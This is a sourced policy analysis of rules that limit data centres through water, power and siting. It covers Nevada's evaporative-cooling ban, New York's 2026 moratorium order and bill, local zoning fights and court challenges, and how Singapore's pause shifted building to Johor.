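Southern Nevada gets almost 90% of its water from the Colorado River through Lake Mead. The region's water managers want every litre used in the Las Vegas Valley to be recyclable and to return to the lake, ArcaMax reported, so they worry more about evaporation than about water that goes down a drain. Evaporative cooling is the region's second-largest consumptive use, after landscaping, and takes nearly 10% of its yearly Colorado River allocation, according to KTNV's *Water required*.

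The Southern Nevada Water Authority passed a resolution supporting a moratorium on new evaporative cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and cities and the county wrote the moratorium into their codes. Henderson's council voted unanimously for its version in 2023. That version covered plans submitted from September that year, permits issued from February 2024 and buildings built from February 2026, according to Credico's *Henderson council votes to ban evaporative cooling in future projects*. The region has approved no permits for buildings with evaporative cooling since February 2024, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Unprecedented’: Data centers want to triple Nevada’s energy grid capacity*.

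The rule is easy to enforce because a cooling tower appears on the building plans, and officials don't need to define AI or a data centre. It covers casinos and big shops on the same terms. But existing systems can stay, and an owner can replace a broken one if the new system uses no more water. The Clark County Bar Association's *What Developers Need to Know About, Amidst the Water Drought* says that tenants who fit out a building permitted before the deadlines may also use evaporative cooling. An AI company could therefore still use it by moving into one of these buildings.

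The Las Vegas Review-Journal estimates that data centres in the Las Vegas area used more than 716 million gallons (2.7 billion litres) of water in 2024. Google's Henderson site accounted for about half. The area's data centres used less than 1% of Nevada's Colorado River allocation, so most of the savings from the ban will come from other buildings. The ban prevents only new use, so existing use can continue.

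Southern Nevada's power supply also favours dry cooling. DRI, a Nevada research institute, projected that 12 planned data-centre projects, most of them in the north of the state, could consume 5,021 to 37,343 acre-feet a year for cooling by 2033, and another 12,448 through electricity generation. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres.) The generation figure works out to about 0.6 litres per kWh of electricity those projects would use, far below any of the break-even points above.

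### How much electricity the ban costs

Akinade and colleagues write that southern Nevada imposed its ban despite an energy penalty of 25–35%. That figure traces back to Amazon, not to measurements in Nevada. Amazon claims that evaporative cooling can cut "operational energy use" by 25–35% during peak summer periods, with results varying by location, but does not explain what operational energy includes. Han and colleagues treat the figure as a share of the data centre's electricity, while Akinade and colleagues in one passage apply it only to the power used for cooling.

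A dry-cooled site with 100 MW of computing might use 40 MW for cooling on a hot afternoon. If evaporation saved 25–35% of the cooling power, it would save 10 to 14 MW. If it saved 25–35% of all the site's electricity, it would save 35 to 49 MW, which is nearly all the cooling power or more than all of it. The larger saving is possible only at a site whose cooling is much less efficient on hot days than in this example. An owner who gave up a 25–35% saving from evaporation would need 33–54% more power, not 25–35% more.

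Two Google sites in Nevada provide better evidence. Over a year, the site that relies mainly on dry cooling had a PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the one that relies heavily on evaporation. For 100 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.2, that difference would add about 8 to 12 MW to average power demand. The dry site is probably the one in Storey County, near Reno, where summers are cooler than in Las Vegas, so the increase under the ban could be larger. The annual average is also a poor guide to demand on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain.

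Josh Langdon of the utility NV Energy told Henderson's council that the switch to mechanical cooling might raise demand but was not a major concern for supply. Nevada's forecasts have risen since then, and the state now expects to need 50% more energy than it projected two years earlier, according to News From The States' *Nye County water board pushes data center moratorium*. That growth comes mostly from the data centres' size rather than their cooling, but it makes every extra megawatt at the summer peak harder to supply.

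Owners can also reduce the extra energy needed to save water. In a two-year trial, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory added a hybrid cooler to one of its data centres and cut on-site WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without using more energy. Amazon has designed servers that tolerate more heat and now uses water to cool incoming air only when it is above about 29°C. A limit on litres would allow this occasional use, which a ban rules out, but officials would have to check a meter every year instead of checking a building plan once.

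### Ratio targets, basin reviews and utility conditions

Singapore, which had earlier paused construction of new data centres, has a WUE target of 2.0 litres per kWh for new sites. Akinade and colleagues call the target a mandate, but it comes from a government roadmap, which normally sets goals rather than legal limits. It is looser than every company average that Han and colleagues collected. The comparison is a little unfair, because Singapore's hot, humid climate offers few days when outdoor air alone is enough for cooling, and Akinade and colleagues put traditional cooling towers at 1.99 to 4.00 litres per kWh. The target would allow 100 MW of computing to consume 1.75 billion litres a year.

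River-basin authorities can assess the total amount of water a data centre withdraws instead of an efficiency ratio. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission, which covers parts of New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland, requires an environmental review of data-centre withdrawals, according to Akinade and colleagues. A reviewer can compare a requested withdrawal with the river's flow in a drought, which efficiency figures do not measure. But basin commissions work separately from the town planners who approve the buildings, and officials usually judge each project alone, so several individually acceptable projects could together withdraw too much water.

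Water utilities have the most direct control, because they can refuse a connection. In 2022 West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa announced that it would consider new data centres only if they could show technology that significantly reduces peak water use. A hyperscale site there had peaked in summer at 4.3 times its average monthly use. The condition addresses the problem of peak demand, but "significantly" leaves room for argument over each application.

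A water system's limited capacity can restrict data centres as a rule would. In Newton County, Georgia, the water system could not supply a data centre that asked for 6 million gallons a day. Data centres served by Loudoun Water in northern Virginia, many of which use dry cooling, took 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that these data centres would need 20 to 50 million gallons if they all used evaporative cooling, while the utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022. They argue that public debate often treats dry-cooled sites as having no demand for water, although some would have used water if they could and now add to the load on the grid instead.

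Developers sometimes pay for more water capacity. Microsoft agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewer works in Leesburg, Virginia, and Amazon has pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana. Han and colleagues suggest that every data centre should add as much capacity as it reserves, so that the town keeps its spare supply for homes and other businesses. Extra funding doesn't solve every shortage, because finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years or more.

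### Disclosure duties

The EU's reporting scheme and its A-to-G label both cover WUE, but neither gives a water utility the amount a site takes on the hottest day. Germany also requires operators to report WUE but sets no binding limit on it.

In the United States, disclosure varies by state and often depends on litigation. Akinade and colleagues list California and Texas as requiring reports on water use, but California's governor vetoed a bill on data-centre water reporting in October 2025, so its requirement may be narrower than the list implies. Citizen groups have gone to court for basic figures about Google in South Carolina and Microsoft in Wisconsin. In The Dalles, Oregon, a court case revealed that Google's data centres used a quarter of the city's water, according to *Navigating AI's Thirst in a Water-Scarce World* (Hajonides, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025). The utility already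 had the meter readings, so a law requiring it to publish them would have cost almost nothing.

In *Water use in AI and Data Centres*, Kenny recommended requiring UK data centres to report their water use by location. The UK had no general reporting duty at the time. Only two-fifths of operators track their water use, and water companies' long-term plans leave out data centres' needs, although England is expected to be short of nearly 5 billion litres a day by 2050. Kenny's sources illustrate the lack of data. One estimates that an average 100 MW data centre uses about 2 million litres a day, while another puts a 100 MW hyperscale site at 2.5 billion litres a year, more than three times as much.

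Forecasts of data centres' water use also depend on assumptions about cooling. Western Resource Advocates' *Data Center Impacts in the West* (2025) projects that data centres in five western states will consume 4.5 billion gallons a year on site in 2030 and 7 billion in 2035 if they use conventional water-based cooling, but many may not. The group wants states to make data centres report their water demand and use efficient methods such as reuse or dry cooling, according to KNPR (2025). Reports on planned cooling systems would help forecasters more than reports on past use, because these sites don't exist yet.

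### Whether water use is water harm

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that water use "is not the same as water harm" because harm depends on where a site withdraws water, how the site uses it and whether it returns the water in a way that sustains local ecosystems. ITIF wants the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard method for counting water, including the water that companies claim to replenish, and to identify water-stressed regions where the government would reward cooling systems that withdraw less. It prefers such incentives to limits on scale.

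Data centres use a small share of national water, and a 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that 83% of data centres used about as much water as a large office building or less. Banning evaporative cooling beside the Missouri River would save water where it is plentiful and increase peak summer demand on the grid. Han and colleagues compare the water used for evaporative cooling on hot days to a battery, because it reduces data centres' demand for power when the grid is under the most strain.

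Incentives work less well than limits where a river basin is already short of water. Hajonides and colleagues found that 45% of the 8,311 data centres they mapped are in basins where water availability is a high risk, although their map does not show how much water each one uses. Akinade and colleagues estimate that data centres in Phoenix would together need 103% of the river water available to them in a drought. A subsidy for dry cooling would lower that figure by an uncertain amount, while a limit would fix it in advance. Replenishment can substitute for a limit only if the water returns to the same basin in the same season, and companies usually report it for much larger areas.

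ITIF's own test would therefore justify strict rules in some places. The case for banning evaporative cooling is strong in southern Nevada, where the river allocation is fixed, evaporated water does not return to the lake, and power plants use little water per kilowatt-hour. In a wet region with an overloaded grid, a ban could do more harm than good, and a peak-day limit set by the local utility would suit the region better.

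In Nye County, a desert county northwest of Las Vegas, the water board has pushed for a moratorium on data centres, according to News From The States. One member, Goedhart, also raised the possibility of limiting or prohibiting evaporative cooling. If water is the only concern, that narrower rule would remove most of the water demand while still allowing dry-cooled sites.

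## Rules on location: zoning, permits and moratoria

Local governments in the United States decide what owners may build on their land, usually before any machines arrive. Rules on location therefore need less technical evidence than any other kind of rule, but they also treat very different data centres alike. Nye County's water board, for example, could ask for a moratorium without knowing how any future data centre would cool its servers or what those servers would compute.

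### How the siting tools work

A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If a use is allowed "by right", officials must approve any project that meets the written standards. Many older ordinances don't mention data centres, so officials have to decide whether one counts as an office, a warehouse or light industry. A classification chosen for a small server building in 2005 may allow a 200 MW campus today.

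A county can instead require case-by-case approval, in which an elected or appointed board hears from neighbours and may refuse a project or attach conditions. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, ended by-right approval for them in March 2025. The change gave the county bargaining power, but developers can no longer be certain that a project meeting the standards will go ahead.

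Setbacks keep buildings and equipment a minimum distance from homes. Fairfax County, also in Virginia, adopted a minimum of 200 feet (61 metres) between a data centre and a residential district in 2024. Noise limits restrict the sound itself. Sound from a single cooling unit falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a unit that measures 65 decibels at 50 metres would measure about 53 at 200 metres. Sound from a long row of units fades more slowly, so a setback alone may not be enough for a large campus. Most ordinances use a decibel scale that discounts low frequencies, so a constant hum can keep neighbours awake while staying within the limit.

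Environmental review requires an agency to study a project's likely effects before deciding on it. Officials can use the findings to set conditions, though the review itself doesn't normally forbid anything. Opponents can sue if the agency skipped something important. An agency can also write one "generic" review for a whole class of projects.

Governments can choose where data centres are built. Frankfurt has steered new ones into designated parts of the city since 2022, and China does something similar nationally with its computing hubs. Moratoria and permanent bans go furthest, because officials only need to establish that a project is a data centre and, usually, how large it is.

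Officials can enforce all these rules with a map, a site plan, a tape measure or a sound meter, without knowing whether the chips are training a model or mining bitcoin.

Data centre proposals can be hard to recognise. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, tells local officials to look out for vague descriptions such as "technology park", newly formed shell companies as applicants, very large plots, and high electricity or water demand, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). Exemptions can also make a rule depend on what the machines do, as they have in New York.

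### New York's bill and the governor's order

On 4 June 2026 the New York legislature passed a data centre moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The moratorium lasts one year, compared with at least three in an earlier New York proposal. In May, Governor Kathy Hochul had said that she was not talking about "a full-out moratorium", as a reporter recalled in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

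On 14 July Governor Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. She acted on her own authority, as Hughes (2026) explains in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, although some outlets reported that she had signed the legislature's bill. The legislature had not yet sent her that bill, which her officials called complicated, according to *New York becomes the first state to impose a data centre moratorium* in The Straits Times.

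| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | Uses or can use 50 MW or more |
| What stops | Every new approval from the state environmental department | Only the department's discretionary approvals |
| Projects spared | Sites already under construction; renewals of and changes to existing permits | Applications that the department had already found complete |
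| Exempt sites | Research sites controlled by a public research institution | Sites used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| When it ends | One year after the section takes effect | When the state completes its environmental statement and findings |

The difference between the two size thresholds may matter less than it appears. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reported 28 large data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW. They average about 346 MW each, far above both thresholds, though some could fall between them.

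The order and the bill also differ in which approvals they stop, which is probably more important. Officials can refuse a discretionary approval or attach conditions to it, as with many permits for wetlands, air pollution or taking water. A "ministerial" approval is close to automatic if the applicant meets the requirements. The order does not stop ministerial approvals, and according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), projects that need only registrations, or coverage under an existing general water permit, still have a clear path. The bill, by contrast, would stop even registrations.

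The order doesn't stop towns and counties from granting their own permits, so a data centre above 50 MW that needs only local approval may still go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Few very large sites are likely to avoid the state department altogether, because rows of backup diesel generators usually need an air permit. But the order gives developers a reason to avoid needing that permit, if they can, by using smaller generators or batteries.

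The order is stricter than the bill in one respect, because it covers the "expansion" of data centres as well as their construction, while the bill exempts changes to existing permits. The owner of a 60 MW site who wanted to add another 60 MW could perhaps proceed under the bill by amending the permit, but would have to wait under the order.

Davis Polk also suggests that developers consider restructuring a project to fall below 50 MW. They could do this by building 49 MW in one county and 49 MW in another, but not by splitting the project between neighbouring plots, because the order counts facilities on adjoining sites together.

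Officials need to know something about the computing to apply the exemptions. The order names Empire AI, a consortium that runs a supercomputer for AI research at the University at Buffalo, among the exempt users. Because of its size, the exemption makes no practical difference for now, but the choice shows that Hochul aimed to control electricity, water and local nuisance, not AI itself. For a commercial site with mixed tenants, the word "primarily" leads to the same dispute over measurement as Norway's "mainly".

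### The environmental statement

The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, completes a generic environmental impact statement. The statement must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul estimated that this would take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

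The legislature's bill has the opposite weakness, because its one-year pause could end before the environmental department's final report, which would be due up to 18 months after the bill became law. New York's moratorium on cryptocurrency mining also ran out before the state had finished its study. Tying the pause to the study would avoid this gap but would let a slow agency prolong the pause.

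The Public Service Commission, which decides the department's cases, published a draft scope on 17 September, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water* (2026). The draft lists topics for the full statement to examine, including groundwater, farmland, wildlife, noise, lighting and public health, and calls for a comparison with taking no action. The public had 48 days to comment, until 4 November. State legislators had asked for 120 days and five public hearings, the same as their own bill would require for its report.

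In a letter described in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), 24 environmental groups said the draft was too narrow because it focused on how data centres connect to the grid. The list of topics seems to contradict them, but their complaint is partly about what the state would assess under each one. They wanted it to assess all the effects of data centres, not only those that follow from new connection rules. If the commission studied noise only as a consequence of those rules, the environmental department would learn little it could use in deciding an air or water permit.

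The commission also held a technical conference on 28 October. Presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centres until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), a press release from the environmental group Earthjustice. On 16 November Earthjustice asked for a second conference on renewable power. Its account of the first is one-sided, but the assumption matters because if the statement compares only gas-powered data centres with no data centres, it will provide little information about the clean supply rules that the state might adopt.

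Good data may be harder to get than agreement on the topics. Fengqi You, a professor of energy systems engineering at Cornell University, told Randolph that data and transparency would be the hardest part (*Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, 2026). Public figures on individual sites are often missing or inconsistent. The state is better placed than outside researchers to get these figures because it can demand them from companies that want permits.

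The department must publish a paper on connecting large loads by 12 February 2027, and the environmental department has until July to decide whether its rules on taking water suit data centres. The state's economic development agency completed its part in September, when it advised local governments to seek community investments of at least $1 million per megawatt from developers, according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. Data centres commonly cost around $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding computers, so the minimum payment would add roughly a tenth to that cost. The agency's president, Hope Knight, justified the payments by saying that data centres "are not major local job generators".

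### The bill in December 2026

The bill was still unsigned in early December. It was on its way to Governor Hochul's desk, and lawmakers were arguing that her order didn't go far enough (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, which technology companies strongly oppose (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

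Most of the bill would outlast its one-year pause. The text published by the New York State Senate would require:

- at least one public hearing in a host community, three months or more before the state grants a permit to a site of 20 MW or more
- separate electricity, gas and water rates for those sites, in full effect by June 2030, so that they bear the costs they cause
- renewable power for a third of the consumption of any data centre with a peak load of 5 MW or more from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040
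- payments by large new sites for heat pumps, solar panels and infrastructure in host communities

For a developer planning a site that will run for decades, these duties matter far more than a year's delay. They probably explain much of the industry's opposition, and why campaigners want a signature even though a pause is already in force.

If Hochul signs the bill, both pauses will apply, and sites between 20 and 50 MW will also have to wait. If she vetoes it, her order stays in place. Both votes in June exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but a veto late in December would leave almost no time for an override before a newly elected legislature takes over in January.

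### Other states and the federal bill

Maine's legislature passed a pause before New York's did. It would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to The Straits Times. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the veto to the lack of an exemption for a particular project with strong community support. Mills accepted the general idea of a pause, so her veto is weak evidence that states will reject such bills.

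Hochul made her order a central part of her re-election campaign and won in November, which shows that a candidate can support a moratorium and still win a statewide election. The New York Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, said that her victory "proves New Yorkers are largely in opposition" to AI data centres, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026), but this overstates the result because people choose a governor for many reasons.

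The change was sharper in New Mexico. When legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, and lawmakers were drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The dispute centres on Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the south of the state for Oracle and OpenAI. One of its early backers, Representative Nathan Small, now supports a moratorium. Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed the July version, suspects that converts like him will weaken the rules that follow.

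Colorado's new governor, Phil Weiser, is less interested in a pause. He wants to sign a law protecting residents from higher electricity bills, but he would consider tax incentives for data centres in towns losing coal plants, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). One state representative is drafting a moratorium on the largest sites. Two competing bills, one to regulate the industry and one to attract it, failed in 2026.

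Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez followed in the House on 24 June. The bill has gained little support. Brookings reports opposition from Republicans and from Democrats who fear losing ground to China. However, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has called for a national moratorium. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

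New York can end the construction pause it ordered by finishing its study, whereas the pause in the federal bill would end only when Congress passed laws on AI. A senator opposed to those laws could prolong the pause by blocking them. Supporters might answer that this condition would give technology companies a strong reason to want the laws passed, which is probably its purpose.

### Cities, counties and the Netherlands

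Most moratoria are local. Brookings counted at least 100 local governments that had approved one by late July 2026. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, published in August, cites a broader count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have a moratorium, as does Seattle, which is studying the effects of data centres in the meantime.

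Many local governments replace a moratorium with permanent standards or let it lapse. Mondaq advises developers that the requirements a county adopts during a moratorium may matter more than the moratorium itself. For example, a six-month moratorium followed by a 300-metre setback requirement could permanently exclude data centres from most of a small town.

In February 2022 the Netherlands imposed a nine-month halt on new "hyperscale" data centres, defined as sites of more than 10 hectares with a connection of 70 MW or more. Since January 2024 a permanent rule has barred them everywhere except in parts of two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, which already had very large data centres. Around the time of the halt, Meta was planning a huge campus at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The council had approved it, but opponents won the local election in March 2022 and Meta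 dropped the plan that summer.

The Dutch limit applies only to sites that meet both conditions, so a nine-hectare campus could use far more than 70 MW. This gap was small when racks drew 10 kW each, but 100 MW of computing now fits into about 500 of Nvidia's newest racks. The limit still serves its main purpose of protecting farmland, but it now does less to restrict electricity use.

### Challenges in court

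Developers have attacked local moratoria on several grounds, and the early results favour them.

Local governments may lack the power to impose a moratorium. Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt one on data centres, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and approved a development checklist instead. The developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court ruled on the argument. In Pennsylvania, the state supreme court held in 2001 that municipalities could not suspend development without authority from the legislature.

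A developer may also have acquired a right to build before a moratorium begins. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW data centre after Chatham County confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed by right. It argues that state law protects such "vested rights" from a later moratorium. Its case is strong if its account of the permit is accurate. New York's order avoids the clearest cases of this kind by exempting complete applications, though Davis Wright Tremaine still lists both vested rights and the governor's power to suspend permits by order as unsettled questions.

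In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre is challenging Imperial County's moratorium. The county used an emergency procedure that requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer says local opposition doesn't amount to one. At a hearing on 28 July, the court pressed the county to identify the harm. Officials who pause development to study the effects of data centres have trouble meeting this test because they don't yet know what the harm will be.

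Developers would probably find it harder to win compensation for the delay itself. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically amount to taking the owners' property. A well-drafted one-year pause should therefore survive such a claim in most cases, but the ruling doesn't help a county that had no power to impose one.

Payments to host communities may be the next subject of dispute. The Supreme Court requires conditions on a building permit to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A town that refused a permit unless the developer paid New York's suggested $1 million per megawatt would have to show that the amount was roughly proportionate to the project's burden. A developer who agreed to pay in a negotiated contract would have much weaker grounds for a challenge. Michigan legislators have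 proposed requiring such contracts before local approval, which would blur the distinction between a negotiated payment and a permit condition.

### Federal power over local rules

No federal agency issues siting permits for private data centres, and Congress has not overridden local rules on where they can be built. President Trump's administration has tried to override state laws on AI, but his December 2025 order told officials to leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure out of their proposal to Congress, apart from general permitting reforms. Republicans in many rural states face local opposition to data centres, so leaving zoning alone was the easier political choice.

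The federal government can avoid local zoning on its own land, and Trump's order on faster permits opened that land to data centres. State environmental rules may still apply there. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, though the Court assumed that the state could not control how the land was used. A data centre on a federal site might therefore be exempt from a county's setback rule but still need a state air permit.

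Congress could go further, using the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model. The act lets local governments decide where mobile-phone masts stand, but they may not prohibit service altogether or refuse a mast because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centres would allow setbacks and noise limits while forbidding moratoria. States can also overrule their towns and counties, whose powers come from state law, and a governor who wanted a project could find that quicker than waiting for Congress.

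### Time to write rules, and the cost of waiting

Vested rights are the best argument for a moratorium. Once a developer has a valid permit and has started building, later standards usually don't apply, and the building may operate for decades. If a county keeps approving projects while it writes noise rules, the largest campus may be exempt by the time the rules are finished. New York had almost 12 GW of data-centre requests waiting, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025.

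A pause also gives residents some influence while they can still bargain. Developers often approach officials privately before the public hears of a project, and residents will find it hard to negotiate once the county has signed. Only one in three Americans approves of the rapid pace of construction, and most would oppose a data centre in their own community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Opponents reply that officials could write the standards without pausing development. Jackson and Bernard found 17 guides and model ordinances that local governments can already use, and a board that approves projects case by case can impose conditions on each one in the meantime. The argument is persuasive for a county with an ordinary zoning code and one proposal to consider, but less so for a state whose agencies lack basic figures on electricity and water use.

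Delay also has costs that supporters tend to understate. A developer that has bought land and reserved a grid connection keeps paying for them, and a town that was counting on the property tax may lose it. Data centres create few permanent jobs, but a town whose paper mill or coal plant has closed may have few other offers. Brookings accepts pauses if officials use them to gather data and negotiate, but argues that pauses won't slow projects already under way or reduce the demand for computing.

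The objection that moratoria have vague aims applies to some more than others. A county that stops permits for nine months to write a noise ordinance has a defined task and a deadline, so residents can tell whether it has finished. The moratorium in the federal bill would end only once laws ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", and members of Congress could dispute indefinitely whether the laws do so. New York's order falls in between because it defines a study but sets no deadline.

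Respecting community consent can also mean allowing construction. Maine's bill would have blocked a project that local residents wanted, and any statewide pause will do the same where towns disagree. Exempting projects that a local government has approved after a public hearing would solve most of this problem. It would also give a poor county a reason to approve a project whose electricity and water costs fall partly on surrounding counties.

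## Whether limits on power, water and place limit AI

A county may pause data centre construction only to write a noise ordinance, but supporters of a federal moratorium hope a pause will also help to govern AI. For that to work, a limit on power, water or land has to reduce the total amount of building, not just move it elsewhere. The reduction then has to result in less computing, which in turn has to slow AI development or make AI safer. A limit that fails at any of these steps can still protect a river or keep electricity bills down, but it will do little to govern AI.

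### Singapore's pause

Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years, and much of the region's growth then took place across the border. The government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land in the five years to early 2021, with 768 MW of computing equipment, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). It had approved 12, with 307 MW, in the previous five years.

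In 2019 the government, worried about electricity and water, told the industry that it would release no more state land for data centres for the time being and would stop their development on existing state land. Because it controlled the land, it didn't need a definition of AI or a size threshold.

Singapore's data centre capacity kept growing despite the pause. It was about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and 1,400 MW by May 2024, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Most of the increase probably came from projects that the government had approved before the pause.

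Singapore's government began allowing new data centres again through competitions with conditions attached. ITPro's *Singapore relaxes its grip on data centre industry with sustainability pilot* describes the terms of the first round, and the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) describes those of the second.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2022 | December 2025 |
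| Highest PUE allowed | 1.3 | 1.25 at full computing load |
| Building standard | Platinum, in Singapore's green rating scheme | Platinum, in the 2024 version |
| Electricity source | No minimum green share reported | At least 50% from approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the building |
| Awarded | 80 MW to four applicants, July 2023 | 200 MW to four applicants, August 2026 |

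More than 20 companies applied in the second round (The Business Times, *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*, 2026). The two rounds awarded 280 MW in the seven years after 2019, or about 40 MW a year, compared with at least 150 MW a year before that. A separate scheme for projects of unusual strategic value may have added more. Singapore has no fixed limit on total capacity (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Limits on Singapore’s Total Data Centre Capacity*, 2026), but the competitions have had much the same effect as a slowly rising limit.

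### Growth in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, has cheaper land, power and water. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, calls Johor the main beneficiary of the pause and puts the gain at $35 billion. The property consultancy JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 MW if companies build everything now planned, which implies about 875 MW today.

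These numbers are too large to consist only of projects that Singapore turned away. At the earlier rate of approvals, a three-year pause would have kept roughly 460 MW out of Singapore, or about 770 MW if the government had approved nearly all of the 768 MW before the pause began. Johor's planned capacity is nine to fifteen times those amounts. The AI boom began just as the pause ended, and companies would probably have wanted large sites in Malaysia anyway. But the pause gave them a reason to start early in Johor, where they could build much larger sites. The pause almost certainly failed to limit computing in the region.

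National figures for Malaysia are harder to interpret. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country had 117 approved data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of them are operating, and projects with a secured electricity supply total 12,300 MW, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). One industry source told The Straits Times that operators may have booked more electricity than they needed to lock in the price. Johari has told parliament that operators will have to pay for contracted power even if they don't use it, which should bring bookings closer to real demand.

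### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has since begun to ration as well. Johor has vetted projects more strictly since 2024 and rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, according to industry guidance reported in The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. In February 2026, in the country's first such protest, residents of Iskandar Puteri in southern Johor protested against a 300 MW site. They complained about dust, water and the loss of a green hillside.

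In November 2025 Johor stopped approving "Tier 1 and 2" data centres because of their water use. A state official said that such a centre could use 50 million litres a day, and according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*, these sites tend to have older cooling systems that use more water. But the tiers rate how well a site can keep running when equipment fails, not how it is cooled. By the earlier estimates for evaporative cooling, 50 million litres a day would cool several hundred megawatts, and few owners would build at that size with so little backup. The ban may therefore exclude few projects, while a Tier 3 site with large cooling towers could still be approved.

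The pressure will probably continue. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) gives a projection of about 31% for Malaysia as a whole and reports that the government is studying higher charges for large users.

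Data centre growth may now move again. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters he was already seeing more enquiries about Thailand, though he thought Johor remained one of the most stable places in the region to build.

### Moves between US states and abroad

There is much less evidence from the United States. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* supports moratoria but accepts that a local one may push a project into the next district with weaker protections. Its one example is a data centre that faced opposition, not a moratorium, in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water.

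Most other claims about displacement are predictions rather than measurements. After New York paused its permits, Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, said that data centres would "just move" to states with more favourable rules (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). In the same article, Daniel Castro of ITIF warned that a moratorium could push investment overseas. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, think that US cloud companies facing restrictions at home might build in Malaysia. These predictions are all plausible. The fall in AEP Ohio's requests does not show whether projects moved, because some of the requested projects were probably never real. Researchers could learn more by checking whether projects that named developers withdrew in one state reappeared in another.

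A company that wants to build abroad has to consider security as well as local rules. Gulf states offered cheap energy and light regulation, but on 7 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

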